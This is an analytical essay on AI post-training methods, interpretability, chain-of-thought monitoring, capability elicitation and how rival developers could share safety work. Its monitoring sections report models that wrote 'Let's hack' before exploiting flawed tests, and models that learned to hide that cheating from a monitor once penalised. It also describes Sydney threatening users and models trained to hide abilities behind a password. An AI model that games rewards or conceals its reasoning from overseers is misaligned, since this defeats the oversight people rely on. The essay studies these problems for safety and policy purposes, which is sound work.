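Researchers have since replaced most parts of the original procedure. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Under the objective above, the best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to ρ × exp(r/β). Solving for the reward gives r = β × ln(π/ρ), plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt. The preference formula depends only on differences between rewards, so this term cancels. A developer can therefore substitute β × ln(π/ρ) for the reward in that formula and train the language model on the comparisons with ordinary supervised methods.

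In December 2022 Anthropic published constitutional AI, a method that replaces some of the human feedback with feedback from a model. A model criticises and rewrites its own harmful answers according to a written list of principles. A model then compares pairs of answers according to the same principles, and those comparisons train the reward model. Anthropic used this AI feedback to make its models harmless, and still relied on human comparisons for helpfulness. But a developer can just as easily write principles about clear prose or tidy code, and obtain millions of comparisons without paying labellers.

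People can also grade the steps of an answer. In 2023 OpenAI researchers had labellers mark each line of a model's solutions to competition mathematics problems, about 800,000 lines in all. The researchers trained a reward model on these marks and used it to pick the best of many attempted solutions. The chosen solution was correct for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for a reward model trained only on final answers. The researchers also considered the method safer, because it rewards reasoning that people have checked and endorsed. In this case the alignment tax was negative, since the supposedly safer method also solved more problems.

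Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, get much of their reward from programs that check the result. OpenAI released its first, o1, in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek described how it had trained a model on mathematics and coding problems with automatic checks. During training, the model's score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from about 16% to more than 70%. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models at this stage because it found that a model under heavy reinforcement learning tends to exploit them, but it used them later to make the finished model helpful and harmless. The mathematical training derives only partly from RLHF. It keeps the loop in which a model writes an answer, something scores it and an algorithm adjusts the model, but it uses no human comparisons.

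Harmlessness training has since come to depend on reasoning. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI published in December 2024, the developer teaches a model the text of its safety policy and trains it to work out which rule applies before it answers. A second model with access to the policy grades the result. A model that reasons better can apply the policy better, so a developer can truthfully describe better reasoning as a safety improvement. Developers in 2026 publish little about how they mix these methods, but a frontier model's post-training probably combines human comparisons, AI judgements and automatically checked tasks.

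### The dispute over its net effect

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, left OpenAI at the start of 2021. Two months after ChatGPT appeared, some people in AI safety were arguing that his work had done more harm than good. *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) defended the work, arguing that researchers could not productively study harder safety problems until someone had built the basic solution and observed how it failed. Several more ambitious proposals, such as training AI systems to debate one another in front of a human judge, also rely on learning from costly human judgements.

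He thought the harm from speeding up AI was small. In his view, training on good examples worked nearly as well as RLHF, and as RLHF became more valuable, it also became more certain that someone else would develop it. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* includes his "wild" guess that his work at OpenAI on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He also argued that holding back useful techniques leads people to underestimate AI for longer, so progress is more abrupt when they notice. He did not claim that all work on RLHF counts as safety research, and he wanted researchers to justify each project by the failure it addressed.

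The first critic to reply, whom Christiano refers to as Oliver, thought RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He also thought ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft equivalent to about $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities. He argued that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

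The two narrowed their disagreement in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. The critic put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have added 2–5% to a total of that size, and estimated that its release had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected the extra money to go to the most ambitious projects. Since he credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, his figures imply that the method accounted for at least four weeks. The critic was more worried that ChatGPT had drawn new companies into the race. All these figures are guesses by people with a stake in the argument, and neither man could observe a world without ChatGPT.

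There is better evidence on whether supervised training would have done as well, and OpenAI's 2022 results count against Christiano on this point. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the supervised model of the same size from which it had started about 73% of the time. This is equivalent to the reward gap of 1.0 in the example above. It is a clear advantage, but smaller than the 85% over GPT-3. Commenters also compared two later OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, which had supervised training, and text-davinci-003, which had RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting a modest difference. But a commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* explained that the supervised model had also used human feedback, because it had learned from answers that human reviewers rated highly. The two models may also have had different initial training.

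In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, insulted and threatened some users. The critic took this as further evidence of how little a chatbot is worth without RLHF, and called Sydney "economically unviable". His argument depends on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot. If the guess was right, the episode shows that harmlessness is commercially valuable in itself, because a company cannot easily sell an assistant that abuses its customers.

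Christiano's position that others would soon have developed RLHF is plausible. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledged that Böhm and colleagues had independently used human evaluations and reinforcement learning to train a summarising model in 2019. Christiano also thought that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have done this or something equally good without him. The critic replied that Schulman cared about safety and might have held back if someone had persuaded him of the commercial effect. The independent work shows that other researchers had the idea, but not that another company would have put it into a popular product by 2022.

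RLHF's contribution to ChatGPT's success is even harder to isolate. Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, said that ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable than earlier models, and that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year. He credited the conversational format and the work to align it with what people wanted. Several commenters argued that a free website and a chat window would have attracted many users even to a less polished model. The 2023 exchange also came before reasoning models. If OpenAI's early work on reinforcement learning for language models sped up their development too, the critics underestimated its effect.

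One commenter argued that if others would have built RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had no net benefit either. Christiano answered that most research has an effect by doing something earlier and in a different way. He conceded more to another objection, that most of the ambitious follow-up work had failed on models of GPT-3's size, so safety researchers could have waited. He had expected debate and similar methods to work on models about 100 times smaller than they turned out to need.

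Christiano's case assumes that a competitor would soon have found the technique independently. Rivals in a joint project can rely less on this assumption. If they are among the few firms able to find the technique, their project gives it to all of them as early as the fastest would have found it, including any firm that would have taken years or never looked.

### An agreement on harmlessness in 2019 and 2026

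Suppose firms A, B and C had agreed in 2019 to collaborate on "preference training for harmlessness". The agreement would have covered a project like OpenAI's, which used paid labellers, a reward model and a language model of under a billion parameters that continued stories or summarised news. No firm had an important product that depended on the method, and OpenAI published code and some of its labels anyway. Yet the firms would have developed almost all of RLHF together, because only the instructions to labellers differed between training a model to be harmless and training it to be helpful.

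In 2026 the same words could describe very different projects. Firm B might take them to mean a shared list of harmful requests and examples of good refusals, which would add little to any firm's general capabilities. Firm A might include the AI judges that grade its models' answers, the software for running reinforcement learning at scale, and the methods for training models to reason about a safety policy. Engineers could hardly work on these together without discussing how much computing each firm devotes to post-training and what its next model will be good at. If the firms had signed their agreement in 2019 and never amended it, they could now be training reasoning models together while still complying with its wording.

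## Interpretability and the monitoring of reasoning

RLHF changes how a model behaves, whereas interpretability tools show what happens inside it, so rivals might expect to share these tools without improving one another's products. Firms A, B and C could build their detector of deceptive answers to read a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. If the firms sell reasoning models, the detector could also read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

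### Reading activations

A language model processes each token in a series of steps called layers, and each layer of a large model produces thousands of activations. The simplest tool for reading them is a probe, a small program that detects one property. To build one for deception, the firms would collect activations from conversations in which they know whether the model deceived the user. They would then fit a weight to each activation so that the weighted sum is higher for deceptive answers than for honest ones. The probe converts this sum into a probability using the same curve as a reward model.

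Suppose a layer had only three activations, 0.8, −0.2 and 1.5, with weights of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.4 and a constant of −0.3. The sum is 0.8 − 0.1 + 0.6 − 0.3 = 1.0, so the probe estimates a 73% chance of deception. Probes need little enough computation to run on every answer, but they depend heavily on their training examples. If most of the deceptive examples were about money, the probe might learn to detect talk of money instead of deception.

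A probe finds only what its builders look for. Sparse autoencoders search for properties that nobody has named in advance. They are useful because a model represents far more concepts than it has activations, so each activation plays a part in many unrelated concepts. The autoencoder rewrites the activations h as a much longer list of features f, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds h from that list. Its training minimises:

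‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × Σ|fᵢ|

Here ĥ is the rebuilt version of h. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

In 2024 Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from its model Claude 3 Sonnet. One represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers held it at a high value, the model kept mentioning the bridge in its answers. OpenAI extracted 16 million features from GPT-4 in the same year. When its researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with versions reconstructed from these features, the model performed like one trained with about a tenth of the compute, so the features missed much of what GPT-4 was doing.

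Circuit tracing maps how features in one layer affect features in later ones. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They said the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

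### Evidence that interpretability improves models

Safety researchers who worry about publishing interpretability work have pointed to induction heads, which Anthropic researchers described in 2021 and 2022. These circuits continue patterns from earlier in a text. If "Marie Curie" has appeared once and "Marie" appears again, the circuit makes "Curie" more likely. One component records, at each position, which token came just before. Another finds a position where that recorded token matches the current one and copies the token at that position.

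The work influenced the design of state space models, which read a text by updating a summary of fixed size. This takes less computation on long texts than attention, the mechanism that lets most language models look back at every earlier token, but early state space models predicted language poorly. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and their colleagues investigated why, using two small artificial tasks. One, modelled on induction heads, required a model to recall which token had followed a marker earlier in the sequence. Guessing would score 5%, two existing state space designs scored 35.6% and 6.8%, and attention scored 100%. The researchers then designed a layer, H3, that could store and compare tokens, and it also scored 100%.

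Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. On ordinary web text, H3 reached a perplexity of 21.0, compared with 24.9 for the older design that did better on the induction task and 20.6 for a standard attention model. A hybrid of H3 and two attention layers reached 19.6.

Interpretability gave the researchers a good test, but they probably could have devised it without interpretability. They needed to know only that strong language models copy earlier patterns, which anyone can observe from the models' outputs, and not how the circuit does it. Researchers had also used recall tasks to test neural networks' memory years before anyone described induction heads.

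Steering is a more direct use of interpretability. A developer adds a chosen set of numbers to a model's activations while it answers, to push the answer in a particular direction. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues used probes to find the components whose activations best separated true statements from false ones, and shifted those activations towards truth. On questions that invite common misconceptions, this raised the truthfulness score of Alpaca, a model built on Meta's LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1%. On the original LLaMA, however, putting a few example answers in the prompt, which requires no probes, worked better than steering.

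In 2025, Constantin Venhoff and colleagues took models without reasoning training and steered them at the moments when a reasoning model would, for example, check its work. This closed up to 91% of the gap between the two kinds of model on mathematics problems, while changing the activations for only about 12% of tokens. However, the method needs a finished reasoning model to decide when to steer, so it would not by itself give a developer a better reasoning model than the developer already has.

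Developers can also use interpretability during training. In August 2025 Anthropic published persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as flattery or inventing facts. By measuring how strongly training examples pointed in these directions, its researchers could predict which data would make a model worse, and they caught some examples that an AI judge had missed. They also limited the unwanted traits during training with little effect on a test of general knowledge. These methods prevented damage without adding new abilities, though another model could do much of the screening by reading the data.

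Firm A's idea of feeding the detector's score back into post-training closely resembles work by Goodfire, an interpretability company. In February 2026 it published a method that uses probes for invented facts as the reward in reinforcement learning. A 12-billion-parameter Google model became 58% less likely to invent facts when it ran together with the probes, and its scores on standard tests held steady. A developer could instead use another model to check every claim, so interpretability probably helped mainly by making the training signal cheaper. Customers would value the result, but it would not count as a gain under a definition of capabilities based on standard tests.

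Most interpretability findings have not led to even this much. In January 2025 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues compared ways of steering a model towards a concept and found that asking for it in the prompt beat every other method they tried, and that sparse autoencoders were not competitive. Two months later, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary probes detected harmful requests better than probes built on sparse autoencoders, and said it would give the autoencoders less priority. The largest known capability gains of recent years, such as those from reinforcement learning on tasks with a checkable answer, did not depend on anyone understanding a model's internal computations.

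The public record may understate the commercial value of interpretability, because a developer that found a profitable use would have reason to keep it secret. Another explanation for the weak results is that the tools are still crude. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that interpretability needs further breakthroughs before it yields reliable tools for overseeing AI agents. If those breakthroughs come, a tool that finds the cause of a deceptive answer could probably also find the cause of a failed calculation. Firms A, B and C should therefore not assume that a project with little spillover in its first year will still have little in its fourth.

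### Reading written reasoning

A reasoning model's chain of thought is the series of steps it writes out. Developers adopted chain of thought because it improves performance, and Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, attributes most of the recent progress in reasoning to it. The safety benefit was a by-product of this capabilities work, which is the reverse of the usual worry that safety research will advance capabilities.

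Korbak and colleagues explain why a model's chain of thought reveals something about its computation. While a standard model produces a token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a late layer can return to the early layers only if the model writes it down and reads it back as text, so a long series of dependent steps has to pass through the chain of thought. On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning only from habit, and the text then gives weaker assurance because the model could do the same work without writing anything.

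A monitor, usually a second model, reads the reasoning a model writes out and flags signs of misbehaviour. Models have written phrases such as "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. In OpenAI experiments published in March 2025, a monitor that read the reasoning caught about 95% of such cheating on coding tasks, while one that saw only the model's actions caught about 60%.

Monitoring a model's reasoning works partly because developers usually reward models only for their final answers, so training does not push the reasoning to look harmless. In one set of experiments, OpenAI researchers penalised a model whenever a monitor flagged its reasoning. After enough training, the model still cheated but stopped revealing it in its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues list less direct ways that training can make reasoning harder to monitor. Training a model's final answers to please people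 can affect its reasoning too, because the same parameters produce both. A penalty for long reasoning can make the model leave out important steps.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict important properties of an agent's behaviour, such as deception. It found that longer reasoning tends to be easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at current scales does not appear to reduce monitorability much. It also found that a smaller model reasoning at length can match a larger model reasoning briefly and is easier to monitor, but uses more computing. OpenAI calls the extra computing a "monitorability tax".

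Suppose firm B's large model costs $10 per million tokens and solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, for a total of one cent. Its small model costs $3 per million tokens but needs 5,000 tokens, for a total of 1.5 cents. Using the small model to keep the reasoning easy to monitor would cost firm B 50% more, and a rival that did not pay the extra could undercut it.

### A joint promise about training

Because of that pressure, safety researchers might want rivals to promise one another not to train on their models' written reasoning. The promise would preserve a monitoring tool for every participant, but it would also be an agreement among competitors about how to make their products. They would be giving up process supervision, an effective technique that trains a model on the steps of its reasoning. OpenAI's 2023 work on competition mathematics showed the value of grading those steps.

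The July 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues came close to a common view without proposing such a promise. Its 41 authors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, who wrote as individuals, not for their employers. They asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when training and releasing models. They also warned that firm commitments to preserve the chain of thought in its present form could rule out better safety methods, since some forms of process supervision might greatly improve alignment. In their view, a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability in return for such an improvement.

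OpenAI stated in 2026 that its graders, the programs and models that score answers during training, do not have access to the reasoning. Because OpenAI adopted this rule on its own, it raises no question under section 1, but OpenAI can drop it without telling anyone.

If firms A, B and C wrote OpenAI's rule into their detector agreement, they would be agreeing to use one method, which is legally riskier than joint research. A customer could argue that the firms had agreed to forgo better mathematics and cheaper, shorter reasoning. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* notes that the plaintiffs in *Buist* already allege an agreement to "reduce the quality of their products". The firms could answer that the rule benefits buyers, because businesses want agents whose misconduct they can detect. After *Professional Engineers*, it would be a weaker defense to argue that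 competition would otherwise force them to abandon monitoring. The customer would also point out that OpenAI had adopted the rule without its rivals' consent.

Enforcing the promise would be another problem, because the reward used in training is among a developer's most closely guarded secrets. An outside evaluator could inspect each firm's training and tell the others only whether it had complied. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they will give external evaluators employee-like access, though not to enforce a joint promise.

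As of late 2026, no group of developers appears to have publicly made such a promise. The closest is the Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), which recommends as an industry norm that developers, "all else equal, prefer not to train CoTs [chains of thought] to 'look nice'". Under this wording, each company is free to decide that all else is not equal. The Forum's members also signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, it covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, so it does not govern how members train their models.

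The joint efforts of September 2026 mostly concern testing and oversight. Mint reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models* that the two companies were negotiating a binding agreement to test each other's commercial models without keeping the data. They were also discussing with Google a standards body that would test advanced models before release, as Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. Six companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September. Its four commitments cover internal controls, a team to oversee them, outside assessment and a board committee, and none concerns training on reasoning. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and those meetings could produce a norm on such training.

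A promise about training would also leave a gap, as reports about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed in September 2026. According to Hashim, an anonymous source said that the model used recurrent depth, a design that passes activations through some of the same layers more than once. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a four-layer model that runs its second and third layers three times, and so performs eight layers of processing before it writes a token. Such a model can do more of its work without leaving text for a monitor to read. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If he is correct, the increase is modest, and a developer could have achieved the same depth by adding ordinary layers.

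Firms A, B and C could keep a promise not to train on reasoning while building models that wrote down less and less of it. To prevent this, they would have to agree on a maximum depth, which would limit the design of their main products. Such a limit would be much harder to present as a term of a detector project.

They could instead agree on how to measure monitorability and leave training decisions to each firm. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two inexpensive measures, legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the text contains the steps needed to reach the answer). OpenAI has released many of its own tests so that other developers can report comparable results. Published scores would let customers and regulators see when the reasoning of a firm's models became harder to monitor, whether because of training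 or architecture. They would not stop a firm from accepting a lower score to get a faster model.

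## Capability elicitation in safety testing

Capability elicitation is the work of getting a model to do its best, so that a test does not understate what it can do. Published scores help customers and regulators only if the testers have done this. Elicitation matters most for dangerous capabilities, because a low score there reassures people. Suppose firm A asks its model once to break into a test computer and the model fails. That reveals little about whether a criminal could succeed after a month of rewording the request, connecting the model to hacking tools and trying again.

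Developers therefore try to match the effort of the attackers they worry about. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes common practice among its members, who imitate attackers ranging from people with free tools and well-known tricks for bypassing refusals to groups able to remove a model's safety training. The Forum also suggests leaving a margin for the better techniques that outsiders often find soon after a release. *The Elicitation Game* tested how well different techniques could uncover an ability that models had been trained to hide unless the prompt contained a password.

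### The tools of elicitation

Prompting takes the least effort of any elicitation method. A tester can show the model a few solved examples or tell it to work step by step. A scaffold is software that lets a model use tools and retry. In a simple scaffold, the model repeatedly runs a command, reads the result and chooses its next action. A scaffold can also collect many attempts and submit the best. Testers use "harness" to mean the scaffold plus the settings that control what the model remembers.

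Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the task and, unlike the other tools, changes its parameters. Testers can also raise the token budget, the number of tokens the model may use to think and act.

The steps that elicit a model's capabilities in safety testing also make a better product. A customer who wants an assistant to repair a program benefits from the same good prompts, working tools, relevant training and time to think. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all sell harnesses at their own prices. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that safety testers work closely with post-training teams, because those teams know how to get the most from a model.

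Some elicitation has little commercial use. Developers often test a "low-refusal" version of a model, with its safety restrictions reduced and sometimes with extra training in the dangerous skill, which few businesses would want to offer to customers. Testers may also give a model a hundred attempts at one question, which few customers would pay for.

Firms A, B and C would need elicitation to test their detector of deceptive answers. If their models lie clumsily during the test, the detector may catch every lie and still miss a skilful one later. The firms would have to train a model to deceive as well as it can, which means keeping a false story consistent over a long conversation and anticipating the user's doubts. Those skills would also make the model better at negotiating and writing fiction.

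### Compute-equivalent gain

Gains from different tools are hard to compare, because ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a biology test may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted such gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is how much extra training compute, or computing spent on initial training, would give the same improvement. If C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute a developer would need to reach the improved score without the enhancement, then:

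compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

OpenAI's 2023 experiment with marking each line of a mathematics solution provides an example. A model with about 200 times the training compute of a smaller one scored 72%, compared with 52% for the smaller model. The extra compute was therefore worth 20 points. Davidson and colleagues put the benefit of line-by-line marking at about 8 points. They assumed that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, which gives:

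200^(8/20) = 200^0.4 ≈ 8

On this estimate, better marking raised the score as much as eight times the training compute would have. The estimate is sensitive to small differences in the gain, since the 6-point gain that OpenAI reported for its largest model gives 200^0.3, or about five times the compute.

Sometimes the data support only a minimum estimate of the gain from elicitation. In a 2021 experiment, a model with 6 billion parameters attempted each mathematics problem 100 times, and a second model picked the attempt most likely to be correct. Together they beat a model with 175 billion parameters that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase in training compute. Training the second model took only about 0.05% of the original training compute, but each answer took about 200 times as much compute to produce.

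Davidson and colleagues took their data from other researchers' papers and ran no experiments. Most of the enhancements they examined had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. They advised developers to test for dangerous capabilities with the best enhancements available and to treat the result as a lower bound on what the model could do.

"AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining" measures an improvement by how many times more training compute would have the same effect, but this unit can mislead. The paper estimates a gain of more than 3,900 times for InstructGPT at following instructions, but finds no gain on many standard language tests. It calls the large figure too optimistic because OpenAI had trained the model on the same preferences that the measure recorded. When extra compute barely raises a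 score, even a modest improvement converts to an enormous gain, such as the 1.2 million times calculated for one mathematics test. The unit also fails for many agents, because a language model without a scaffold cannot run code, however much compute went into training it.

### How far scores move

METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, tested GPT-4 before and after post-training on 195 fairly easy tasks, such as repairing a server or building a simple web service, with a limit of 500,000 tokens per task. Before post-training, GPT-4 completed 5% of the tasks in a basic scaffold. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023 completed 30% in the same scaffold. This improvement was about as large as that from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4.

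METR's researchers then tried to do better by improving the prompts and tools and training a reward model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions at every step. Success rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. OpenAI's ordinary product work had therefore added far more than the testers' special effort. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, since the researchers spent only a day or two on prompts for the untrained GPT-4. They also lacked full access to the later model and might otherwise have got more from it.

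More recent work also suggests that making a sound scaffold more elaborate adds little. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's own scaffolds with Anthropic's and OpenAI's specialised coding products on time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Neither product did better than METR's scaffolds with Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.

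Larger token budgets have had clearer effects. The UK government's AI Security Institute built a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model it tested could finish on fewer than 30 million tokens, which is $300 per attempt at an assumed price of $10 per million. A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, so a model may fail for lack of tokens rather than lack of skill.

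Token budgets also affect results outside security. On software engineering tests, success rates rose by about 25% when AISI increased the budget from one million to ten million tokens, according to The Decoder's *UK AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. When AISI used models to look for weaknesses that defenders could repair, it expected them to find more with larger budgets.

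A change in test setup recently produced a large gain on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The nonprofit ARC Prize runs the test and scores a model partly on how few moves it needs. Its standard harness discarded a model's private reasoning after each move and deleted the oldest moves once the record grew long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the effect of keeping the reasoning and replacing deletion with compaction, which summarises a long record. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding product already used both settings.

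OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize also found that the harness had a large effect when it tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that keeps the reasoning and uses compaction. Those scores come from different levels of reasoning effort. At the highest level, the model scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% in the other, and at the low level it scored 17.5% and 98.0%. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

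These findings are compatible if the largest gains come from fixing a setup that limits the model. METR's scaffolds were probably already adequate, so Claude Code and Codex had little to improve, whereas ARC Prize's standard harness removed information that OpenAI's models had learned to use. ARC Prize has a good reason to keep its harness, which tests every developer's model under the same conditions. For a safety test, however, 62.7% would have seriously underestimated what Astra's users could achieve with features that OpenAI offers to any developer.

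### Shared practice so far

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist for its own researchers. They choose a baseline and a method of analysis, run a pilot study, and keep test material out of the data they use to develop a technique. They look for obvious failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and keep trying prompting techniques that might help. They report both what worked and what did not, so colleagues do not repeat failed approaches. AISI wants common practices across "the AI safety, security, and broader capabilities communities", presumably because the skill is the same in all of them.

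The Frontier Model Forum based its *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* on interviews and workshops with safety experts from its member companies, which compete with one another. Its later brief, *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), warns that testing only in English may miss technical knowledge that a model could draw on in other languages. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The Forum's advice on elicitation is general. For example, it tells testers to consult post-training teams but does not describe any member's training methods.

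Developers publish little more on their own. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compared reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that none fully described how testers had elicited the model's abilities. Rivals that want to compare dangerous capabilities therefore have to exchange elicitation details that they do not publish.

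### From a score to a recipe

Firms A, B and C could limit their exchange to a score, a test, a scaffold or a fine-tuning recipe. Each gives the recipients more reusable know-how than the one before it.

If lab A tells rival lab B only that its model solved 40% of a set of hacking tasks, B's engineers learn almost nothing about how to improve their own model. They also cannot tell what the 40% means, because a different harness or a larger budget might have produced 90%. B will reasonably ask what harness and budget A used, and A's answer will include some of the know-how that sharing only the score was meant to protect. If A has not yet released the model, the score is also competitively sensitive.

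When rival firms share a capability test, each can run it privately, and their results become much easier to compare. But developers already use automatically graded tasks for reinforcement learning, so a shared test of this kind can also become training material. If one firm shared its hacking tasks, another could train its model on them and improve its programming, which would make the test useless for measuring that model. A ban on training with the tasks would help, but the first firm could not easily check that the other had obeyed it. Sharing red-team conversations carries a similar risk.

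Firms that receive a scaffold get working software. METR's 2026 comparison suggests that a firm with a competent scaffold would gain little from a rival's. A scaffold designed around A's model also may not suit B's. The benefit would go mostly to the firm furthest behind. If C's agents regularly lose track of long tasks, A's compaction method could improve everything C sells, even though A shared it for a test of deception. Publishing the scaffold would spread that benefit beyond the three firms.

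A fine-tuning recipe specifies the training examples, reward and settings that raise a model's skill. This is post-training know-how, which accounted for the jump from 5% to 30% in METR's experiment, so firms could sensibly refuse to share it. But an attacker who steals a model's parameters can fine-tune it, and if only A knows how to draw out the dangerous skill this way, B and C may test their models too weakly and wrongly conclude that the models are safe. The firms could instead tell one another that fine-tuning raised the score by 30 points and keep the method secret. B would then know that its test was inadequate, but not how to fix it.

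### Dangerous domains only

The firms could freely share elicitation methods, but only for dangerous subjects such as biological weapons. This works best when a method improves a model only in that subject. For example, training examples that teach a model to troubleshoot work with a dangerous virus would do little to improve its poetry or accounting. But these examples would be dangerous if they leaked, so rivals have a security reason not to share them even if they have no commercial value.

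The restriction is much weaker for hacking. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), which draws on discussions among member companies, calls many cyber capabilities "inherently dual-use" because defenders need them too. A model that can find flaws in software well enough to attack it can also help the software's owner fix them, and companies will pay for that.

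A method developed for a narrow subject can also work in others. Training one model to pick the best of another's attempts began with school mathematics, and Davidson and colleagues pointed out that developers could apply it to instructions for biological experiments. The method transfers just as well in the other direction, so if A teaches B how to train a model to judge laboratory protocols, B can use the same method to train one to judge legal contracts.

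Developers also use general tests to decide whether a new model needs a full safety assessment. They often compare its scores in knowledge, reasoning and software engineering with an older model's, because those scores tend to rise together with dangerous skills. A rule that limited the firms to dangerous subjects would exclude some of their most useful early warnings. It might also exclude their deception detector, since a model can deceive in a conversation about anything.

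### An outside tester

Each firm could instead give its model to an independent body and receive only its own results. The firms would not see one another's methods, and the tester could apply the same budget and a comparable harness to all three models. This probably separates safety work from capabilities work better than the other limits do, but that depends on what the tester learns and what it passes on.

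A tester that lacks a developer's know-how may underestimate the model, as happened when Astra was tested with the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness. The developer then has to explain how to run its model well, and a tester that serves several developers accumulates know-how from all of them. This happens easily. In its 2024 work, for example, METR thanked OpenAI for technical support and Anthropic for collaborating on the early fine-tuning experiments. There is no sign that METR passed one company's methods to the other, but a careless tester could do so by using what it learned from one developer to improve its tests of another's model.

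Confidentiality agreements reduce that risk, but they may leave outsiders wondering what the company would have refused to let evaluators publish. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it received sensitive information under such an agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

The tester may also know more than the developer. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), one purpose of outside testing is to examine safety claims with methods that the developer has not used. If such a method draws a dangerous ability out of B's model, B needs to know how in order to judge whether its safeguards are adequate, but the explanation may also help B improve its product. OpenAI's engineers say that ARC Prize's analysis of an earlier model's failures led them to look closely at how GPT-5.6 Sol played the games. They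 now recommend the resulting settings to developers who want better performance.

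## Shared red-teaming and preference data

Firms can exchange test scores without revealing much about their methods. Pooling conversations reveals more, because records of one model's failures can also be used to train another. What firms A, B and C could gain from their 50,000 pooled red-team conversations depends on what each record contains.

### What the records contain

Anthropic published one of the largest early collections of red-teaming data. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company paid 324 crowdworkers to talk to its models and try to make them behave badly. At each turn the model gave two answers and the worker picked the more harmful one, so the attacks also produced preference labels. Each of the 38,961 records holds the conversation, the worker's description of their plan, a rating of its success from 0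 to 4, and the model's type and size.

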